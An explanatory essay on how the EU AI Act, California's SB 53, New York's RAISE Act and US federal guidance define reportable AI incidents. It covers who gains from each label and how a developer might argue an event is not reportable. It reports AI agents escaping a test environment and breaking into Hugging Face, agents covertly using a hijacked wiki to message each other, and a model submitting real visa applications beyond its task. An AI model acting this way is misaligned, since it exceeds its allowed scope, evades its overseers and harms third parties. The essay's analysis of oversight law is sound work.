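# Defining Reportable AI Incidents When the Label Has Legal Consequences

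## What the incident label decides and who gains from it

Governments have begun to require companies that build AI systems to report dangerous failures, as they already require of airlines and drug makers. In everyday use, an "AI incident" is any event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, but the legal terms are narrower. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of a list of grave harms. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois use "critical safety incident" for the events that frontier developers, the companies that train the most compute-intensive models, must report. These terms are new, so the people who now have to apply them have little past practice to guide them. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing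 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The same event can be reportable under one law and not under another. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills internally when the models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own agents were behind it, according to the chronology in Arnold and Llerena (2026), *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The break-in was reportable under the EU AI Act, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. California said the break-in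 did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53, its frontier AI law, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Hugging Face's own description of the intrusion also changed. The company reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. What had looked like a crime now looked more like an accident, though the agents' actions were the same.

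The incident label can determine whether a company must report an event and how soon. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model carries what the Act calls "systemic risk" must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. If the episode was a serious incident, the filing date determines whether OpenAI obeyed the law; otherwise, OpenAI had no deadline.

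Under the AI Act, a company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and may face civil claims as well, as the law firm Latham & Watkins warned its clients in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The label can also have consequences under insurance policies and contracts. If, hypothetically, Hugging Face had a policy that covered only malicious intrusions, Delangue's conciliatory remark would be the insurer's best evidence against paying a claim. Similarly, if a Hugging Face customer had a contractual right to terminate after a "security breach", it would have reason to dispute the word "accident".

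Almost everyone who has to classify an event has a stake in the result. A developer gains if the event is "not reportable", because it avoids the filing and the fine and creates no official document for a plaintiff's lawyer to quote. An insurer gains if the event is "excluded" from coverage. A customer gains if the event is a "breach", which may let the customer leave a contract it already regretted. Officials have interests too, because declaring a serious incident commits them to an investigation and invites questions about why they did not act sooner. The same party can also want opposite labels for different audiences. A company that tells its regulator an operator made a mistake may tell its insurer that the AI system failed, if the policy pays for AI failures.

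A company that sells an AI tool has reason to deny that the tool caused an incident, even when no statute is involved. In February 2026, after the *Financial Times* linked disruptions at Amazon Web Services to the company's own AI coding tools, Amazon said the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI", and also objected to the word "outage", as Engadget reported in *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, attributed the 13-hour disruption to a malfunction of the tool, Kiro, in its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026). Amazon, unlike the OECD, sells access to Kiro, and it chose the description that did not blame its product. Both descriptions are defensible, since an AI tool with too many permissions and the employee who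 granted them can both be causes.

### The legal vocabulary

A trigger is the fact or finding that brings a duty, exclusion or payment into effect. In an incident law it may be a death, a sum of damage or an official's decision. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from insurance cover. Whether a drafter puts a phrase in the grant of cover or in an exclusion affects who bears the burden of proof, and so who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In American insurance disputes the policyholder ordinarily has to prove that the loss falls within the cover, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. So the policyholder must prove that an AI system was the cause if "caused by an AI system" is in the grant of cover, and the insurer must prove it if the phrase is in an exclusion. Where the logs are incomplete, who has to prove the cause can decide the case. The problem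 is worse under incident laws, because an authority that wants to fine a developer for not reporting must show that the event was reportable, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

Under the rule of contra proferentem, a court reads an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, which in insurance is nearly always the insurer. The rule applies only once a judge has found ambiguity, usually by asking whether the words allow more than one reasonable reading. Judges who state that test confidently are often reluctant to find a text ambiguous, according to the legal lexicographer Bryan Garner in *Ambiguity in Law*. Disagreement between the parties is not enough, because any litigant could then create an ambiguity by disputing the text, as Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) point out in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*. The closest equivalent for statutes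 is the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in criminal laws in favour of the defendant. A legislator who leaves a reporting duty vague therefore cannot count on a court to resolve the doubt in favour of disclosure, and if the duty carries criminal penalties, the court may well resolve it against disclosure.

Most experience with such disputes comes from insurance. Hoffman (2025) observes in the *Harvard Business Law Review* that cases depending on the interpretation of take-it-or-leave-it contracts are rare outside insurance.

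A near miss is an event that could have caused the listed harm but did not. If a model escapes its test environment and does nothing further, the escape is a near miss under a definition based on harm, but a full incident under one that lists escape as an incident. Safety investigators value near misses because they expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt, while companies have good reason to prefer that they stay unlabelled. In *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the OECD bases its reasoning on the disruption that followed the escape, so the same reasoning would not have applied if Hugging Face's defences had held.

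Drafters also choose between rules and standards. They fix the content of a rule, such as "more than 50 deaths", in advance, while a standard, such as "significant harm", gets its content when someone applies it to what a company has already done. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases its economic analysis on this difference in timing. A rule usually takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to interpret, both for the person deciding how to act and for the adjudicator. People can more easily work out what a rule requires, so they are also more likely to comply with it. But rules catch some harmless events and miss some harmful ones.

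If a rule costs D more to draft than a standard and saves s each time somebody applies it, the rule becomes cheaper overall after D/s applications. AI incidents of any one kind are still rare, and many are of new kinds, which favours standards by this measure. But Kaplow's comparison concerns the cost of finding out what the law requires. It leaves out what happens when the people who decide what a standard means after an incident have a financial stake in the answer, as they usually do with incident labels.

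A rule does not remove the problem either, because it can be unclear whether a word covers an unusual case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of language. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle, a toy car or a pair of roller skates is one, and the rule's author may never have thought about them. In an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay that Solan and colleagues describe, all 67 participants agreed that a man who had eaten a cake and denied it had lied. Asked about a man who called in sick so that he could go to a match but turned out to be ill, 57% said that he had lied, 31% said that he had not, and 12% could not decide. Agreement broke down when one feature of the standard case was missing, and new technology constantly produces cases like that.

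### What a disputed label is worth

Simple arithmetic shows why weak readings get argued. Let V be the value of a label to the party that wants it, p the chance that its reading wins, and c the cost of contesting. The party does better by contesting whenever

pV > c.

Suppose V is $1.4 billion, the size of the drug maker Merck's insurance claim after a 2017 cyberattack, and p is 5%. Then pV is $70 million, so a party with only a 5% chance of winning can still justify spending up to $70 million on lawyers and experts. Any argument that raises its chances by one percentage point is worth another $14 million. Better drafting lowers p, but at these stakes it cannot lower it enough, because even a reading with a 1% chance of winning justifies spending $14 million to argue for it. A drafter who wants fewer disputes also has to consider V, the amount of money that depends on a single word.

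The formula assumes that each dispute is a one-off and that the party is risk-neutral, which does not describe insurers. An insurer that has sold the same clause to thousands of customers has all of those policies at stake in a single dispute, so its V can far exceed the disputed claim.

Extending the model to both sides shows when they will settle. Suppose the claimant puts its chance of winning at p₁ and the insurer puts the claimant's chance at p₂, with costs c₁ and c₂. The claimant will accept no less than p₁V − c₁, and the insurer will pay no more than p₂V + c₂. No settlement suits both if

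(p₁ − p₂)V > c₁ + c₂.

With $1.4 billion at stake and combined costs of $100 million, a gap of just over seven percentage points between the two forecasts is enough for the parties to go to court.

A developer that doesn't report an event is fined F only if the regulator learns of the event, with probability q, and then rejects the developer's reading of the definition, with probability 1 − p. The expected fine is therefore q(1 − p)F. With a fine of €15 million, a 20% chance of discovery and a 50% chance that the regulator rejects the reading, the expected fine is €1.5 million. A developer that expects a report to cost more than that in bad publicity and lawsuits has a financial reason to conclude that the definition doesn't apply.

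### How preference colours reading

The p in all of these formulas is a party's own estimate, and people estimate it badly. *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2011) surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. Each student read an ambiguous federal statute with the facts of a real Supreme Court case and said which side ought to win as a matter of policy. The researchers also told the students to set that preference aside and choose the better reading of the text.

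The students could not keep their preferences out of their readings of statutes. In a case about whether the word "knowingly" in a child pornography statute extended to the performer's age, the share who chose the defendant's reading ranged from 16% to 89%, depending on which side they wanted to win. Asking what the drafters had intended helped little. Asking which reading ordinary readers of English would prefer helped more, and the share choosing the defendant's reading then stayed between 57% and 63% in every group. The researchers pooled four cases and scored both preference and reading on a four-point scale. A one-point change in preference moved the students' own readings by about 0.53 points and their estimates of ordinary readers' views by 0.21, so asking about ordinary readers reduced the bias without removing it.

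In the two cases where Farnsworth and colleagues report forecasts, students' predictions of what a court would do also followed their wishes. Reframing the question therefore does not remove the bias. This matters for the settlement formula, because two honest parties with opposite interests will tend to make forecasts that are too far apart.

These findings come from first-year students with policy preferences, and may not apply to general counsel or to people with a fee or bonus at stake. Earlier rounds of the research found no significant difference between students at the start and end of their first year, which suggests that a little training does not remove the effect. It is less clear whether decades of practice do. The researchers cite Supreme Court justices' votes in divided criminal cases since 1953. The share of votes each justice cast for the government in constitutional cases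 correlates at 0.94 with the share in cases about statutes and rules, though the two kinds of text have little in common. This is consistent with the students' behaviour but does not prove that the cause is the same.

Solan and colleagues found a bias that affects people even when they have no preferred outcome. They gave each of 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park one of two short insurance disputes. In one, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and participants judged whether "pollution" had caused the illness. In the other, blasting at a ski lodge shook a neighbour's house, and participants judged whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. Participants then guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Sixty-four judges at a conference answered the same questions.

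| Readers | Disputed term | Yes | No | Can't decide | Average overestimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Pollution | 45% | 42% | 13% | 19 points |
| Laypeople | Earth movement | 40% | 40% | 20% | 23.5 points |
| Judges | Pollution | 12% | 61% | 27% | 26 points |
| Judges | Earth movement | 23% | 71% | 6% | 15 points |

The judges agreed with one another more than the laypeople did, but those in the minority thought they were in the majority. The seven judges who saw earth movement expected 71% of their colleagues to agree with them, and 23% did. Psychologists call this false consensus bias, and Solan and colleagues cite earlier work finding that people still show it after a researcher explains it to them. A judge who thinks nearly everyone shares her reading will find no ambiguity, so she will not apply contra proferentem, the rule that protects the policyholder.

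The experiment also tested for self-serving answers. Half of the laypeople read a policy that covered pollution or earth movement, and half read one that excluded it, so that "yes" helped the policyholder in one version and the insurer in the other. The version made no detectable difference. Of the 30 people in each group, 14 said "pollution" when that meant payment and 13 when it meant refusal, though groups this small would have revealed only a large effect. The result is consistent with that of Farnsworth and colleagues, because the laypeople were strangers in a queue with no reason to care who won, whereas the law students, like a developer's lawyers, had a view on who should win.

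A better definition of "pollution" might not have prevented the trouble. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, tested a similar idea with 1,380 people recruited online and 25 terms from consumer insurance, each with an explanation adapted from an insurer's published materials. Participants still overestimated agreement with their own answers by about 15 points in the disputed cases. One policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". The number was precise, but the wind had driven waves into the house, so the dispute was about the word "from".

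Waldon and colleagues also wrote cases that they considered clear. Where they thought the policy plainly did not apply, only 72% of participants agreed, and the researchers concede that they probably showed some false consensus bias themselves. Anyone who drafts an incident definition runs the same risk, and checking costs little. The study paid participants 85 cents each, less than $1,200 in all.

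## The legal definitions now in force, clause by clause

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act sets the test for a serious incident. An "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system qualifies if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the way critical infrastructure is run
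- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act never defines "incident" on its own, so the definition depends almost entirely on the four results, one of which must actually have happened. A malfunction that almost killed someone does not qualify. The infrastructure clause covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. If an AI controller blacks out a city and engineers restore the power by evening, the company that supplied the controller can argue that the disruption was not irreversible. The blackout would still qualify if it caused a death or a large property loss.

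The fundamental-rights clause does not mention severity, so on its face it would cover the unlawful rejection of one job applicant. But unlike the other clauses, which depend on facts, it requires a legal conclusion. A company that reports under it is telling a regulator that somebody, possibly the company itself or its customer, broke EU law.

Article 73 puts the duty to report incidents with "high-risk" AI systems on their providers, the companies that develop a system and market it under their own name. The high-risk category covers sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety parts in regulated products. The provider must report to the national regulator (the "market surveillance authority") of the country where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood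 of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is ten days, and the duty begins as soon as the provider suspects a link. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states).

The start of the reporting period is open to dispute in two ways. The period can start before the provider knows of the incident, because the Act counts from the awareness of the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system. A hospital's discovery could start the manufacturer's 15 days. The period also runs from awareness of the *serious incident*, and an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that knows a patient was badly hurt but doubts that its software played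 a part can therefore claim that it is not yet aware of anything reportable. For deaths, the suspicion wording largely prevents this argument, but the 15-day rule has no equivalent.

None of these deadlines starts until someone notices the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 while Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was testing it. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police department heard about it in early October. Had the tip been a reportable event, a deadline counted from awareness would not have started during the first two months.

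Article 73 also lets a provider file an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes without first telling the authorities. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Medical-device makers, and some other providers subject to equivalent reporting rules, report only fundamental-rights infringements under the AI Act. If an AI diagnostic device contributes to a death, the report normally goes through the medical-device system instead.

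### Which EU duties apply today

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it may currently bind nobody. According to the law firm Steptoe, an EU regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. The amendment postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, has the same dates.

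Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed sections, so its date did not move, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of those sections. Until December 2027, a provider can argue that no system is yet legally high-risk, so it cannot be "a provider of a high-risk AI system". The regulator could reply that the postponement was meant to spare companies the design and documentation requirements, for which the technical standards were late, and that a hiring tool is high-risk because of what it does. The provider's reading looks stronger on the text, since the rule that would classify the tool does not yet apply.

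Older products may stay outside the Act for longer. Article 111(2) has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, and the 2026 amendment clarifies that if one unit was lawfully sold before the cut-off, the grace period extends to every later unit of the same type and model. It ends when the design changes significantly, so whether some systems fall under the Act at all will depend on what counts as "significant".

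The amendment also changed who receives some reports. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these categories report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The AI Office would supervise a developer's recruitment tool built on its own model, while a national regulator would still supervise the same developer's power-grid controller, so two authorities could apply the same definition to one company's products.

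Article 99(4) of the EU's AI Act lists the provisions whose breach incurs fines, and Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is not on the list. For companies under the AI Office, the new Article 75c extends the same fines to every applicable provision, listed or not, so they cannot use the omission as a defence. For other companies, whether a breach of Article 73 incurs a fine depends more on national penalty rules. The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company resists an inspection or ignores a binding decision. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

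### The Commission's draft reading

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version in time for August 2026. The Commission's page still presented the text as a draft in May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed.

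The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or vague, and that industry had criticised them as confusing. The draft guidance clarifies several of them. It treats misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. Its example of indirect causation is an AI system that misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment and harm the patient. For serious harm to health it borrows from medical-device law, so that life-threatening illness, impairment of a bodily function or a stay in hospital would qualify. Damage to infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, the physical plant must be rebuilt.

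The boldest proposal in the Commission's draft guidance is to make infringements of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere significantly with rights in the EU Charter on a large scale. This is a sensible way to keep authorities from being overwhelmed by individual complaints, but neither "significantly" nor "large scale" appears in the clause being interpreted, and guidance does not bind courts. If a provider did not report a single discriminatory decision, it could cite the draft in its defence, but the person it rejected could argue that the text of the Act required a report.

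### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A separate regime covers the models on which many of these systems run. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendment left it alone. (Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.)

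The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty took effect. OpenAI's takeover of the German wiki and the Hugging Face break-in both happened between those dates. No case has tested whether the Commission could punish a delay that began before August 2026 and continued after it.

Article 55 does not define "serious incident" and relies on the definition in Article 3(49). That definition covers incidents involving an AI *system*, while Article 55 binds the maker of a *model*, so a developer could argue that a model under test in its own laboratory is not yet a system. The argument is weak when the model runs as an agent with tools, since an agent fits the Act's description of a machine-based system operating with some autonomy.

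The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code from July 2025 that most of the leading Western developers signed. Its safety chapter turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods, which run from the day a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the event. That awareness is easier to establish than awareness of a serious incident, and harder to postpone by disputing causation.

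| Result | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate tier |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | No such category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

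Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and self-exfiltration means the model copies them out itself. The five-day tier matters most here because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. Signatories have promised to report such breaches within five days, but a developer that never signed could argue that a break-in with no injury, lasting disruption or serious property damage is not a serious incident under the Act. The Code cannot add to the statute, and the 2026 amendment describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". European Parliament Research points out that following the Code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised technical standard would.

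After the first report, signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, the reports should include any patterns connected with the incident, such as data on near misses. The EU system therefore collects near-miss data only as context for a more serious incident. The Commission published a template for these reports in late 2025. As act legal notes, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

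### California's four categories

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It does without a general phrase like "serious harm" and lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
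- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's presumption. The weights and loss-of-control categories require an injury, though one person's minor injury is enough. Stealing a model's weights is therefore not a critical safety incident until someone gets hurt, however dangerous the model is. The deception category is the only one that can apply before any harm occurs, but a developer has nothing to report under it unless every one of its conditions is met.

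The catastrophic-risk category relies on a separate definition, under which a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

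"Materialization" is the vaguest word in this clause. Suppose a model helps to make a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but an early quarantine limits the toll to three deaths. A developer would read the clause as requiring more than 50 casualties, the threshold in the law's definition of the risk. The state could answer that the risk did materialise and that the three deaths are "harm". Both readings are reasonable. The rule of lenity, which resolves doubt in a defendant's favour, has less force here because the penalties are civil.

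The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage, so a billion-dollar drop in a victim's market value does not reach the threshold.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, under the reporting section reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a model that escapes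 and threatens lives but has not yet hurt or deceived anyone. The rule therefore excludes most emergencies at the stage when a warning would be useful.

A report must give the date, a short plain account of the event, whether it involved internal use of the model, and the reasons why it qualifies. A developer must therefore explain why the law requires it to report. Members of the public can also file through the portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes, but Cal OES must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES will publish an annual summary without names, which will tell outsiders how many events developers thought qualified but nothing about the events they decided did not qualify.

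Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, can be fined for failing to. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these companies, compared with 3% in the EU. Under the odds assumed earlier, the expected fine for not reporting is $100,000.

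### New York and Illinois

New York began with a much wider definition. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a "safety incident" as critical harm or any of four kinds of event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of it. These were a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of the model. A developer would have had to report an escape even if it had injured no one.

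Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it towards California's model, which it did in 2026. New York now uses California's definition of a critical safety incident and its catastrophic-risk threshold. Only the reporting deadline remains from the stricter approach. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The law sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

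A shorter deadline does little for the public if the developer decides when it has "determined" that an incident has occurred. New York's 72-hour deadline also doesn't apply to events that the shared definition leaves out, and New York dropped the part of its draft that would have covered most of them.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same label and the same threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. Because the three states share this wording, developers don't have to classify each event three times, and an interpretation that succeeds in one state can be reused in the other two.

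### The federal position

The federal instruments are a set of voluntary commitments, a demand and a guidance document. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November 2026. The deadlines Reuters reported in December for carrying out the accord cover internal safety teams, outside auditors and control standards, but not incident reporting.

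In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had strayed from a test, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report such incidents "immediately" and repair any damage without delay, according to Hoefer. Staff had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Days after making the demand, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents. The demand has the strictest deadline of any of these instruments but the least definite trigger, since examples like breaches and hacks give a developer little help in deciding whether a harmless escape counts.

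The closest thing to a federal definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices for what it calls an "SI control incident" and Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, calls a rogue AI agent incident. An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that breach its operator's policies or safeguards, whether those are meant to keep the agent to its task or to maintain human oversight, even if no outsider is harmed. The visa applications look to Hoefer like a control incident, although they injured nobody and so could hardly be a critical safety incident in California.

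An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so its obedience does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The agencies define a control incident as one whose source is the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident as one whose target is a system or its information. One event can be both. An agent that exploits a misconfiguration left by a careless employee can still cause a control incident, which somewhat weakens the "user error, not AI" defence that Amazon used in February.

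NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near miss as an occurrence that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. An escape without damage already counts as a control incident, so a near miss is something short of an escape, such as a blocked attempt.

The definition has weaknesses that would matter if it were used to impose fines. The agencies give no scale for "significant", leaving severity scores to future work and advising each company to set its own criteria. The operator also writes the policies that an agent must compromise under the definition, so a company with loose rules will have fewer breaches than a careful one, although the agencies limit this problem by counting implicit policies as well as explicit ones. An agent's instructions can also be broad enough to make "uninstructed" debatable. If staff tell an agent to win a hacking exercise by any means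 and it attacks a real company, the operator can deny having directed the attack or claim it was part of the task, depending on which label suits it.

Federal guidance could acquire legal force through California's law. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to comply with that document instead, but failing to comply after making that choice violates California law. The statute does not require the document itself to be binding. It is arguable whether the October guidance is equivalent. Its definition is wider than California's, but it is advice, and Cal OES would have to decide whether advice can be a "standard".

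### The OECD's terms

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, and no legal duty depends on them. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms resemble the EU's four, but also include harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. A serious AI incident is one that leads to a death or a serious form of one of those harms. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the term covers near misses and some dangers that never came that close to causing harm.

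The OECD definition closely resembles Article 3(49), but it counts harm from the use of a system that worked exactly as designed. In the EU, a provider can try to argue that a scam run with a properly working voice generator involved no "incident or malfunctioning", although "incident" is vague enough to cover it. The OECD also requires a breach of rights to be *serious* before it makes an incident serious. The EU legislators left that word out, and the Commission is trying to restore it through draft guidance.

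The instruments compare as follows. "Who decides" means who classifies the event first, and who can then disagree.

| Instrument | Trigger | Harm threshold | Near misses | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Incident or malfunction of a high-risk system leads to a listed result | A death, other serious harm, or a rights infringement | Outside | Provider, then national authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness |
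| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | The same results; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The same; a breach need not injure anyone | Only as background to a report | Provider, then AI Office | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories |
| California SB 53 | One of four listed events | Any bodily injury, or harm or risk tied to the catastrophic threshold | Only deception that subverts controls | Developer, then Cal OES and the Attorney General | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
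| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | Developer, then the state | 72 hours from determination |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | An agent's significant uninstructed action compromises its operator's controls | None | Defined separately | Developer, by its own criteria | Voluntary |
| OECD terms | Development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm | Any listed harm; serious harm for a serious incident | Covered as hazards | Whoever adopts the terms | None |

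## Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable in California

The Hugging Face break-in was the first widely publicised test of SB 53's definition, which had been in force for a little over six months. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, but nobody had told the agents to leave their test environment or attack another company. California alleges that around 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial harm.

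Every category of reportable incident in SB 53 concerns a frontier model, so the break-in could not be reportable unless at least one of the models had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Arnold and Llerena describe both as frontier models. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the transparency reports SB 53 requires do not have to state how many operations training took. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could start by arguing that its model fell below the threshold.

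### The categories that require harm

The category for stolen or altered model weights does not apply, because the agents broke into another company's systems and OpenAI's own weights were not the target.

The catastrophic-risk category comes closer to covering the break-in, because OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far below the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data could count towards the $1 billion, but five datasets would make up little of it. The state could have argued for the looser reading of "materialization", under which any harm from the right kind of event is enough. That reading would make almost any damaging cyberattack by an agent reportable, which is hard to reconcile with such high thresholds.

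Loss of control describes the break-in best, but it is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted on an online forum, attributes this condition to "new amendments", which also applied it to the theft of weights. Without it, OpenAI would have had little room to argue that the break-in was not reportable. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but agents that leave a closed environment and attack an outside company for days would meet most definitions. The legislature named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its concerns in the findings that open the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

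### The deception category and its evaluation clause

The remaining category, deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, does not require an injury, but an incident must meet several conditions at once. Arnold and Llerena, writing in the month of the break-in, thought the break-in might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all.

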